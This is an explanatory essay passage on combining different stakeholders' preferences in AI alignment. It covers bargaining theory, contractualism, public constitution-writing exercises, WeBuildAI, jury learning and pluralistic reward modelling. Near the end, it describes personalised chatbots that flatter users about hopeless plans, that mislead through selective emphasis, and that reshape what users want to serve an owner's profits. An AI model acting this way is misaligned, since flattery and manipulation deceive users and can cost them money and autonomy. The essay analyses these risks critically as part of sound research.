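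Some philosophers have tried to keep the bargaining but make its starting point fair. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* describes one tradition in which an agreement is fair if everyone gains compared with a fair starting point. This would rule out Rosa's threat, but it is less clear how to treat her savings, which might come from years of extra work or from a will that left Mina out. Before the bargaining begins, somebody has to judge whether the starting point is fair.

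### When principals expect different things

People can also strike deals because they expect different things to happen. Harsanyi's theorem assumes that everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is. Critch dropped this assumption and looked for policies that are Pareto optimal for a machine with two principals. A policy is Pareto optimal if, when each principal judges by their own expectations, no other policy is better for one without being worse for the other.

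Suppose two farmers share a robot that starts out giving their interests equal weight. One thinks the chance of rain tomorrow is 0.8, and the other thinks it is 0.4. Critch proved that under a Pareto-optimal policy, the robot multiplies each principal's weight by the probability that principal gave to what it then observes. If it rains, the new weights are in the ratio

0.5 × 0.8 : 0.5 × 0.4

which makes them 2/3 and 1/3. If it stays dry, they are in the ratio 0.5 × 0.2 to 0.5 × 0.6, so the first farmer's weight falls to 1/4 and the second's rises to 3/4. The robot also uses each farmer's own beliefs when it estimates how well an action would serve that farmer.

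*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows why two principals who share a robot would both want it to give more weight to the preferences of whoever forecasts better. Suppose the robot is about to divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, while Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake, each of them gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

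A robot with fixed weights can't offer Alice and Bob this deal. Whatever the cake's colour, the robot gives all of it to Alice if her weight is above 2/3, gives all of it to Bob if her weight is below 1/3, and splits it if her weight is in between. A robot whose weights can shift is able to settle a bet between them.

Both of them want the bet, but they can't both be right about the cake. If red and green are equally likely, each gets 15 on average, less than the 20 each would get from splitting the cake. A policy can therefore be efficient, judged by each person's own expectations, and still leave everyone worse off on average.

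Shifting weights would also favour well-informed principals. An insurance company that shared a system with its customers would probably predict better than they did, so over time the system would serve the company more and the customers less, giving the customers a reason to leave. Critch and Russell note that such a contract helps only if the parties will still honour it after the bets have been settled.

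The theorem has two other important limits. It assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. If Alice learned that Bob had already seen the cake, she should change her mind rather than bet against him. The theorem also doesn't determine the initial weights. As Critch says, a policy that serves only one principal is Pareto optimal too, though nobody would expect two countries to agree to it.

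### Standards that people could accept

Contractualists have a more demanding idea of agreement. They think a rule is justified only if the people it affects could accept it, or could not reasonably reject it. Mina might sign the timetable because of a threat, but the threat would give her no reason to think the timetable is fair.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's version compares people's objections one at a time. The woman who lives beside the delivery depot would lose 50 units from night deliveries, while no customer would lose more than 0.01 units without them. Her objection is stronger than any customer's, and the customers can't combine theirs, so she can reasonably reject the deliveries. This protects her, whereas adding up utilities did not. But her objection would still be the strongest if each of the 10,000 customers would lose 49 units, and most people would then want to take the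 number of customers into account.

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, brought this tradition to AI alignment in 2020. Gabriel argued that even if someone discovered the true moral theory, they probably could not convince everyone else with evidence and reasoning, so building it into powerful machines would impose one group's values on the rest. He proposed that alignment researchers should instead look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can regard as fair.

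Gabriel considered three ways to find such principles. One is to look for principles that people already support for different reasons, as many religious and secular people support human rights. But the most widely accepted rights are mainly protections against harm, which give an AI system little guidance about what to do for people. Rights to goods such as healthcare would give more guidance, but they have less support.

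Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thought they would probably want AI to be safe and open to human control, and might insist that it benefit the worst-off most. But Harsanyi used a very similar thought experiment to argue for maximising average utility, so this method can lead to different principles. That leaves Gabriel's third suggestion, that real people debate the principles and vote on them.

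Gabriel and another philosopher, Geoff Keeling, developed the argument in a 2025 paper on alignment as "the fair treatment of claims". They reject two popular targets for AI: following people's intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless. They think both targets give too little guidance to systems with many different uses (abstract on PhilPeople's *Geoff Keeling* page). They also think neither adequately addresses the need to justify what AI systems do to the people they affect (University of Oxford notice for a talk by Gabriel). Instead, they argue that AI should follow the principles that fair processes produce, which can vary with the context (University of Oxford, *A Matter of Principle?*, 2025).

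Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would make the standards more specific by setting separate ones for each role that AI fills. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, while an assistant should not assume that it knows what its user wants. If Nadia asked which of her two jobs to take, a good assistant would help her understand them without pretending that one was better. It would also refuse to harm other people directly, and might try to talk an angry user out of harming them.

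On this view, the people affected by a system negotiate its standards. Landlords and applicants might agree that no screening system should reject someone over one missed payment without giving them a chance to explain. They wouldn't need to agree on how much a flat was worth to Sam or Priya. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even self-interested companies could accept such standards, because everyone would gain from fewer conflicts. They add that RLHF already works somewhat like this, since annotators often judge whether an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, rather than whether they would enjoy it.

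### Imagined consent, absent parties and deadlock

Most people affected by an AI system will never take part in negotiating its standards. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that systems could often follow norms that people would agree to if they did negotiate. In a well-known objection to this kind of argument, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin said that a hypothetical agreement doesn't bind anyone. If Sam would have accepted a fair screening rule last year, that doesn't mean he has accepted one.

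Contractualists can answer that they use imagined agreement to test whether a rule is fair, not to replace actual consent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also point out that real agreements always have gaps, and that people can't renegotiate for every new case. When an applicant has an unusual visa, a screening system has to rely on some guess about what landlords and applicants would have agreed to.

That guess could easily favour whoever built the system. An agency could simulate a reasonable version of Sam who always accepts its decisions. In *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, Gabriel and Franklin discuss resource-rational contractualism, in which people or machines use mental shortcuts to approximate what everyone would agree to. They suggest basing it on impartial deliberation. This should make the simulation less like a negotiation that the stronger side wins, but Sam still needs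 some way to object if it misrepresents him.

Future people and animals can't object for themselves. Under a theory based on mutual advantage, they have no bargaining power because they have nothing to offer and can't walk away. Contractualists who ask what people could reasonably reject can do better, since someone else can object on behalf of a person not yet born. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder. They suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent members of the public who lack the technical knowledge to take part. These representatives may have interests of their own, and somebody has to choose them. Bachmann and colleagues want such questions of influence settled democratically too, perhaps by a council that takes advice from experts.

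The parties may also fail to agree, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this often does little damage. If two families can't agree on how to share a robot, each can use its own. Deadlock is more dangerous when one party's system harms others, but they hope people would still agree on minimum safety standards. They also argue that adding up preferences would cause even more disagreement, because people would have to accept a single scale for comparing everyone's gains and losses.

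This is a fair point against adding up preferences, but it understates how much deadlock can help one side. If an agency can screen tenants as it likes until somebody passes a rule, it has a strong reason to prolong the talks. It is in the same position as Rosa when she can buy her own robot.

Parties can also agree on a word and mean different things by it. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a dispute over Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition system. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition to compare photos of members of Congress with arrest photos. The system wrongly matched some members, 40 per cent of whom were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the system was unsafe for police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used a lower confidence threshold than Amazon recommended for such a serious use. Both wanted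 the system to be safe, but Amazon meant safe when customers followed its instructions, and the ACLU meant safe for the people whose faces it scanned. Dobbe and colleagues propose formal channels for dissent before, during and after such choices.

Even a clear list of principles leaves much undecided. Suppose a chatbot's principles include both giving accurate information and reducing anxiety, and a patient asks it about an alarming symptom. Two annotators who accept both principles may prefer different answers because they rank the principles differently. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares annotators to judges, who also have to apply conflicting abstract rules, and argues that annotators have too much discretion and get too little scrutiny. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which a list of principles creates a false impression of ethical behaviour. Negotiators therefore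 need to discuss hard cases as well as principles.

### Asking the public

Several AI developers have tried to find out what real people would agree to. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a language model. Participants voted on short statements about how AI should behave and could add their own. They cast more than 38,000 votes on over 1,100 statements. Software identified two groups with different voting patterns, and the organisers favoured statements that had support in both.

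To do this, they multiplied the groups' rates of agreement. A statement would score 0.18 if 90 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of the other accepted it, and 0.36 if 60 per cent of each did. As in Nash bargaining, a proposal does badly if either side gets little from it. But these participants voted without bargaining, so neither group could give way on one statement in return for another.

The resulting constitution from this project, called Collective Constitutional AI, shared about half of its ideas with Anthropic's own. A model trained on it did about as well in tests of language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's version, and showed less social bias. The project identified views that participants already shared and left out those they didn't. For example, participants disagreed about whether AI should put the common good before individual rights, so neither view went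 into the constitution, though a chatbot would still have to favor one over the other when the two conflicted.

In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind described in *Science* a system meant to help people reach agreement. They named it the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who wrote about reaching agreement through reasoned discussion. Small groups of people in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions, such as whether to lower the voting age. A language model drafted several statements of the group's common ground. A second model predicted how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule used these predictions to choose one. Members then criticised the chosen draft, and the system revised it.

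More than 5,000 people took part in the experiments. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. After the discussions, group members were on average about 8 percentage points closer to agreement, so the system seems to have produced some agreement as well as finding it. The revised statements also gave weight to the minority's criticisms, which a simple majority vote would not have done. But no participant was bound by the result, and it is easier to endorse a carefully worded paragraph than to accept a decision that requires a sacrifice. The members also exchanged views only through the machine, so its wording could have influenced their final positions.

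OpenAI has asked the public about its Model Spec. In February 2025 it reported pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and proposed rules. *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, gives results from about 1,000 people in 19 countries, roughly a third in the United States. Participants read between 5 and 20 requests on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec.

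The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. They mostly agreed on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and disagreed mainly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80 per cent figure may overstate how much the participants agreed with the Spec itself. They never read it as part of the study, and the model that applied it had already been trained on human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the rules.

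OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. A language model looked for patterns in them, proposed new wording, and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. A researcher also read the answers and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed, for instance, that people wanted the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method had missed. OpenAI adopted some changes, postponed others, and rejected some on principle or as impractical. It did not check with the participants that the final proposals matched what they had meant.

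This study measured agreement but did not help produce it, because participants never discussed their answers with one another. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that most participants shared, left their disagreements for later research, and acknowledged that no single default would satisfy everyone. It also had reasons not to treat the answers as votes. For example, participants judged each conversation separately, so someone might reasonably approve of one persuasive political message without considering the effect of a campaign sending out millions.

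None of these exercises was a negotiation between equals. If the participants disagreed with the company, it could keep its existing rules, and they had nothing to withhold. In March 2026 OpenAI said it was still investing in collective alignment as a way for the public to give feedback. Bachmann and colleagues want to go beyond feedback and involve stakeholders in decisions throughout development, starting with whether to build the system at all and including what data to collect, which kind of model to build and what to train it for. People who could refuse to let the system be built would have something to bargain with.

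## Keeping different stakeholders' preferences apart inside a system

People who negotiate over an AI system need to know where they disagree, and a single pooled score doesn't show this. Engineers can instead keep people's preferences apart by building a model for each person, a model for each group, or a set of models that covers the range of views in a population. These methods need different kinds of data and fail in different ways. With any of them, somebody still has to decide what the system should do when the models conflict.

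### A model for each person

The most direct method is to fit a separate model to each person's choices. Each model predicts how one person would rate or rank any option. Engineers need to record who made each choice and collect enough choices from each person.

Storing millions of such models is no longer the main obstacle. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes adapters, which are small sets of adjustments that engineers can add to one shared model. S-LoRA, a system for serving adapters, can run thousands of them at once from a single graphics chip.

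Getting enough data about each person is harder. The six or so conversations per person in PRISM were too few to estimate anyone's preferences reliably, and a new user has no history. Engineers can fill the gaps with data from similar people, but the predictions will then be wrong for anyone whose preferences differ from those of the people they otherwise resemble.

### WeBuildAI and the food deliveries

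A project in Pittsburgh made up for the shortage of data by working closely with a few people for a year. The charity 412 Food Rescue takes surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Employees decided where each donation went, sometimes more than 100 times a day, and often chose what was convenient. As a result, 20 per cent of the recipient organisations received 70 per cent of the donations.

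The charity wanted an algorithm to help, but its stakeholders had different interests. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers driving time. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so this rule would give less to the people who need food most.

For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) recruited three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (counting a couple as one) and six people from donor organisations. They modelled participants individually rather than by group. Each participant compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in distance, local poverty, the time since their last donation and other features. A learning algorithm fitted weights to these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, compare its decisions with the learned model's, and keep whichever better matched their beliefs.

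Here is a simplified example with three possible recipients:

| Recipient | Distance from donor | Local poverty rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nearby pantry | 2 miles | 5% |
| Shelter | 5 miles | 40% |
| Distant pantry | 12 miles | 50% |

Suppose a staff member's model adds one point for each percentage point of poverty and subtracts two for each mile. It gives the nearby pantry 1 point, the shelter 30 and the distant pantry 26. A volunteer's model subtracts 20 points a mile, so it ranks the recipients from nearest to farthest. A donor's model gives the same ranking. A model for someone at a recipient organisation subtracts only half a point a mile, so it ranks the distant pantry first, the shelter second and the nearby pantry last.

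The researchers used the Borda count to combine the rankings. With three options, it gives 2 points for each first place and 1 for each second place. The shelter wins with 5 points, ahead of the nearby pantry with 4 and the distant pantry with 3. If the system used the same models but counted only first places, the food would go to the nearby pantry.

The project also had to decide how much influence each group should have. With one vote per participant, the recipient organisations would have had more than twice as many votes as the staff. The charity's staff saw the recommendations and the average rank each group's models had given every option, so they could tell whose preferences a delivery went against.

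When Lee and colleagues tested the algorithm on past donations, it distributed food more equitably than the employees had, without making deliveries less efficient. Participants felt confident that their models represented them, and they considered the combined algorithm fair. Building the models also revealed inconsistencies in how the employees made decisions.

These results are encouraging, but they come from a small group. Only 15 participants completed all the individual sessions, and all but one of the participants were white. People who help to design a system may also trust it more than others would. The clients who ate the food had no models of their own. Staff at the recipient organisations represented them, partly because clients rarely knew how the deliveries worked.

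### Jury learning

Few organisations could spend a year interviewing everyone whose judgement they need. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) instead tried to use an existing dataset to predict whether individual people would judge online comments "toxic", a loose term for abusive or otherwise unwelcome content. In the dataset, five people rated each of 107,620 comments on a scale from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic). If a rating of 1 or more counts as toxic, the raters disagreed with each other about 36 per cent of the time.

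The researchers trained a model to predict how each of the 17,280 annotators would rate a new comment. Its predictions were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary classifier that made one prediction for everybody. The ordinary classifier did especially badly for Black annotators, with an average error of 1.12, which jury learning reduced to 0.65.

The operator then chooses characteristics such as race, gender and political affiliation for the 12 seats of a jury. The system draws annotators who fit, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this for 100 juries and uses the median result, so that one unusual draw has little effect.

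Suppose older annotators would rate a comment 2 and younger ones 0.5. A jury with six of each averages 1.25, so the comment counts as toxic, but a jury with three older and nine younger members averages 0.875, so it doesn't. The system can search for the fewest seats that would have to change to reverse a decision, which here is three.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to fill the jury seats for an imaginary platform, and analysed the choices of 16. The share of non-white jurors was 2.9 times as high as in the original data, and the share of non-binary jurors 31.5 times as high. On average, these juries reversed 13.6 per cent of the ordinary classifier's decisions. The reversals were mostly on more divisive comments, about which pairs of annotators disagreed 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the rest.

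Some of the reversals may be due to better predictions rather than the moderators' choice of jurors, because the two systems differed in both. The study also can't show that the new decisions were better, since people disagree about which decisions are right.

Jury learning still combines people's judgements by a rule. It averages the ratings within each jury, takes the median across juries and uses 1 as the cut-off. But the operator's choice of jurors may matter more than any of these steps. An operator could fill a jury with racists, and the system would reproduce their judgements. Gordon and colleagues want operators to publish the make-up of their juries, and warn that a platform might use a jury to avoid blame for its own policies. The jurors have little control. Someone who once rated 20 comments could become a juror on thousands of others without seeing them or hearing the other jurors'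 reasons.

### A model for each group

Modelling groups takes less data from each person than modelling individuals, because engineers can combine the choices of everyone in a group. The engineers need to know which groups each annotator belongs to, and they get one set of predictions or answers per group.

The main weakness is that members of a group disagree with one another. Gordon and colleagues tested a version of their model that was given annotators' characteristics but not their identities. Its average error was 0.81, and it improved on the ordinary classifier by less than a third as much as the full model did. People in narrower groups might be more alike, but the groups soon become very small. In one test, only 54 annotators were Hispanic, male and conservative.

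People also belong to several groups at once. Ten overlapping groups can produce 1,024 combinations of membership, too many to model separately. In October 2026, Brodkey and colleagues published a method that keeps one policy for each group and gives each person a blend of their groups' policies. Each person in the training data makes one comparison, which the method uses to update the policies of all their groups.

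With enough data, no group as a whole would clearly prefer some other single policy to what its members receive. Brodkey and colleagues use this result to derive an upper limit on every group's distortion, the factor by which its average utility can fall short of what the best single policy for that group would achieve. Nash learning guarantees the same limit only for the population as a whole.

In the study of coffee ratings, Nash learning gave the worst-off group a distortion of 1.28, compared with 1.12 for choosing among the four coffees at random. Training one policy for everyone therefore left that group further from its best option than no training at all, although it raised the average for the whole population. In a second test, a language model playing 16 different characters, rather than people, rated explanations of why the sky is blue. The worst-off group again did better with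 this method (1.07) than with Nash learning (1.36), but these figures are weak evidence about real readers.

The method works only if somebody names the groups in advance and the system can tell which ones a user belongs to. If group membership is unrelated to preferences, the guarantee is no better than Nash learning's. Because the guarantee applies to group averages, someone whose tastes are unusual for their group may still get answers they dislike.

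### Types learned from the choices

Sometimes nobody knows which groups matter. Left-handed and right-handed people may want a robot to pass them things on different sides, but the training data may not record which hand they use. Engineers can then look for types of people in the choices people make. This requires only people's comparisons between options, without names or group labels, and produces a complete reward model for each type.

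Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues keep different people's preferences apart with a process of elimination called lexicase selection. They start with many random reward models, shuffle the recorded choices and go through them one by one. If the first choice favours passing on the left, they drop every model that favours the right. They skip any choice that no remaining model fits, and stop when one model is left or the choices run out. Then they shuffle the choices again. If a choice that favours the right now comes first, a different model is likely to survive. They make small random changes to the survivors and repeat the whole process.

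The types that emerge may not match any real group of people. Suppose people compare a long, a medium and a short summary, and opinion is evenly split on every pair. Half of the people might rank them long, medium, short, and the other half the reverse. Or half might rank them medium, long, short, and the other half short, long, medium. Nobody likes the medium summary best in the first case, while half of the people do in the second, but the anonymous comparisons are identical. According to *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025), infinitely many mixtures can fit the same data of this kind.

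### Pairwise calibration

Halpern and colleagues can't recover the true types, so they aim only to reproduce the splits in people's choices. A set of reward models is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the share of models that score one answer higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The models can have different weights, so the share of models means their share of the total weight.

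If p is the share of people who prefer answer A to answer B, and q is the share of models that rank A higher, the error for that pair is

(q − p)²

Suppose 75 per cent of people prefer A to B. If a single reward model ranks A higher, the share of models favouring A is q = 1, and the squared error is 0.0625. With four equally weighted models, three of which rank A higher, the error is 0. Matching the split is harder across many pairs, because the same models have to fit all of them. Halpern and colleagues prove that a fairly small set of models can come close, however many people there are. Halving the average error that can be guaranteed takes roughly twice as many models.

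In practice, they train one model, train the next on the errors that remain, adjust the weights and repeat. They don't need to know who voted, but they need several votes on each pair, and many datasets keep only the majority's choice. Small panels also make the target imprecise. If 60 per cent of the population prefers A, the share who prefer it in a random panel of four will typically be off by about 24 percentage points.

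The researchers tested sets of up to eight models on four datasets, three with human votes and one with scores from other models. On new questions, sets of two to four models already matched the splits better than any single model that always sides with one answer could. Adding more than about six helped little.

That benchmark is easy to beat when opinion is divided. A single Bradley–Terry model can also predict a 75 per cent split, but a chatbot trained to maximise the model's score will still favour one kind of answer. With the set of models, engineers can train a different chatbot on each one and keep the minority's preferred answers available.

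Some models in a set may favour answers that almost everybody rejects. Halpern and colleagues prove that engineers can remove the models that disagree with people most often, with a limited loss of calibration. However, a model may disagree with most people because it represents a dangerous view or because it represents a harmless minority, and engineers can't tell which from the rate of disagreement.

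### Three aims for a pluralistic system

Even a perfectly calibrated set of models doesn't determine what a chatbot should say to the next user. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three aims. Suppose a user asks whether schools should ban phones, in a country where 60 per cent of people want a ban, 30 per cent want limits and 10 per cent want neither.

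An Overton pluralistic chatbot would explain all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable. This approach suits requests for advice, but somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive evidence supports it or many people agree with it. If developers set the limits too wide, the chatbot may give a fringe claim the same space as a well-supported one. An early system from 2024 used separate models for different communities and another model to summarise their views. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present the range of views on its own.

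A steerable chatbot would adopt whichever viewpoint the user asked for, such as that of a head teacher who wants a ban. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes adapting models to particular cultures as a popular use. Developers have to decide which viewpoints to allow, and it can be hard to check that a chatbot has adopted one. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) tested how faithfully models followed different organisations' ways of making decisions. In one field, models that differed greatly in how faithfully they did this were about equally accurate, so testing only their answers would not have shown whose values they were following.

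A distributionally pluralistic chatbot would give each answer as often as the population does. If 60% of people supported a ban, it would recommend one in 60 conversations out of 100. This is useful for simulating a survey, but someone who wants advice would get an answer chosen at random. Harmful opinions would also appear as often as people hold them. Developers would have to choose which population to match, which is difficult for a chatbot that people use all over the world. Sorensen and colleagues reported early evidence that standard alignment training made models match the spread of public opinion less closely.

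Halpern and colleagues explain how a calibrated set of models could serve each aim. The system could show or merge the answers from all its models, use the model that best fits the user's stated preference, or pick one at random according to the weights. They add that on very contested questions a neutral answer or a refusal may be better than any of these.

### Private answers and shared outcomes

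In a paper presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Gârbacea argues that language models should learn each person's preferences instead of pooled ones. The paper compares pooling to making shoes in a single size. If 60 per cent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 per cent prefer answers with caveats, pooled training produces direct answers for everybody, while separate models could give each person the kind they prefer.

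The argument is very strong for private answers like these, because the developer has no conflict to settle. The size of the benefit is less certain. Gârbacea cites improvements of 15 to 30 per cent on a benchmark of personalised writing and classification tasks, but participants in PRISM-X only slightly preferred a model fitted to them over a pooled one.

The food deliveries are different because each donation can go to only one place. However accurate the models were, the charity would still need the Borda count or some other rule to combine them, as with Russell's billions of models. But keeping the models separate would let the staff notice if the same recipients kept losing, a pattern that a single pooled score would hide, and the staff could then make it up to them.

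Gârbacea accepts that some behaviour must be the same for everyone, including whatever affects other people. But people disagree about those universal rules too, so somebody has to combine their preferences or overrule some of them. One of the paper's main objections to aggregation, that no method is neutral between values, applies equally to the rules it exempts from personalisation. Gârbacea suggests setting these rules through open deliberation that people can contest, as legal systems do. That is reasonable, but it means personal preferences can replace aggregated ones only where one person's outcome doesn't affect other people.

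Designers can sometimes replace a single outcome for everyone with a separate one for each person. For example, a platform could predict each reader's judgement instead of appointing a single jury, and hide only the comments that reader would find toxic. This would work well for swearing, but not for a comment that gives a woman's home address, because hiding it from her would not stop a stalker from reading it.

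### Stereotypes, privacy and flattery

Separate models can misrepresent the people they are supposed to serve. Sorensen and colleagues warn that steering a model by broad attributes can reduce people to stereotypes. Halpern and colleagues cite evidence that language models told to imitate a particular viewpoint often give inconsistent or stereotyped answers. Jury learning reduces this risk by predicting each person's ratings and showing the operator how each juror compares with others in the same group. But the operator still chooses jurors by category, and may treat one woman's predicted rating as the view of women in general.

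A system that stores more about people also puts their privacy at greater risk. Gârbacea notes that seemingly harmless preferences about style and content can reveal someone's politics, health, finances or sexual orientation. Gordon and colleagues worry that outsiders could recover jurors' private characteristics from the data. Pairwise calibration is safer for privacy because it doesn't require voters' identities. But without them, nobody can check whether the same people lose every time.

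Flattery may be the hardest of these problems to notice, because users enjoy it. Suppose a user who has always preferred answers that praise her work shows a chatbot a business plan. A model fitted to her choices will predict that she wants praise again, even if the plan is hopeless. PRISM-X found the same fault in pooled training. But with pooled data, other people's preference for blunt answers can partly offset hers, while a model fitted only to her choices has nothing to offset it.

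Gârbacea also warns that a system could gradually change what people want to suit its owner's profits, then appear to be merely giving them what they want. It could also make people so comfortable with their present values that they never reconsider them. Gârbacea replies to critics that pooled models influence people too. In a 2026 study cited in the paper, heavy use of language models led to a nearly 70 per cent increase in essays that stayed neutral on a contested question. This is a fair warning about pooled models, but a system that makes everyone more neutral is still less able to exploit one person's weaknesses than one that has studied those weaknesses.

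### Personalisation within bounds

In 2023, Hannah Rose Kirk, who later led the PRISM studies, and three colleagues proposed "personalisation within bounds", in which a system adapts to each user only inside limits that apply to everyone. Gârbacea's version sorts behaviour into three categories:

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Free to personalise | Tone, length, format, level of expertise |
| Personalise with safeguards | Contested values, sensitive or emotional subjects, vulnerable users |
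| The same for everyone | Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, content that harms others |

Users should also be able to see, correct and delete what the system has learned about them. For subjects in the middle category, Gârbacea wants systems to be open about how they adapt and to avoid reinforcing harmful patterns. More generally, systems should keep showing people views that differ from their own.

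Under these rules, the chatbot could be gentle about the business plan but could not tell the author that the plan will succeed. It could give a more patient explanation to someone who thinks accurate statements about vaccines are propaganda, but not a false one.

The boundary is less clear for emphasis, which Gârbacea groups with style and tone as something systems may adapt. A reply could spend five sentences on the strengths of the business plan and one on the licence its author can't get. Every sentence would be true, and she might still go ahead and lose her savings. To protect her, a limit would have to cover the overall impression an answer gives, which is much harder to test than the truth of each sentence.

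Halpern and colleagues instead suggest keeping the number of models small. With six or eight to choose from, nobody gets a chatbot shaped around their own prejudices, and auditors have far fewer systems to examine than if every user had their own. But users with uncommon needs may find that none of the models suits them, and users who are free to choose can still pick the one that always agrees with them.
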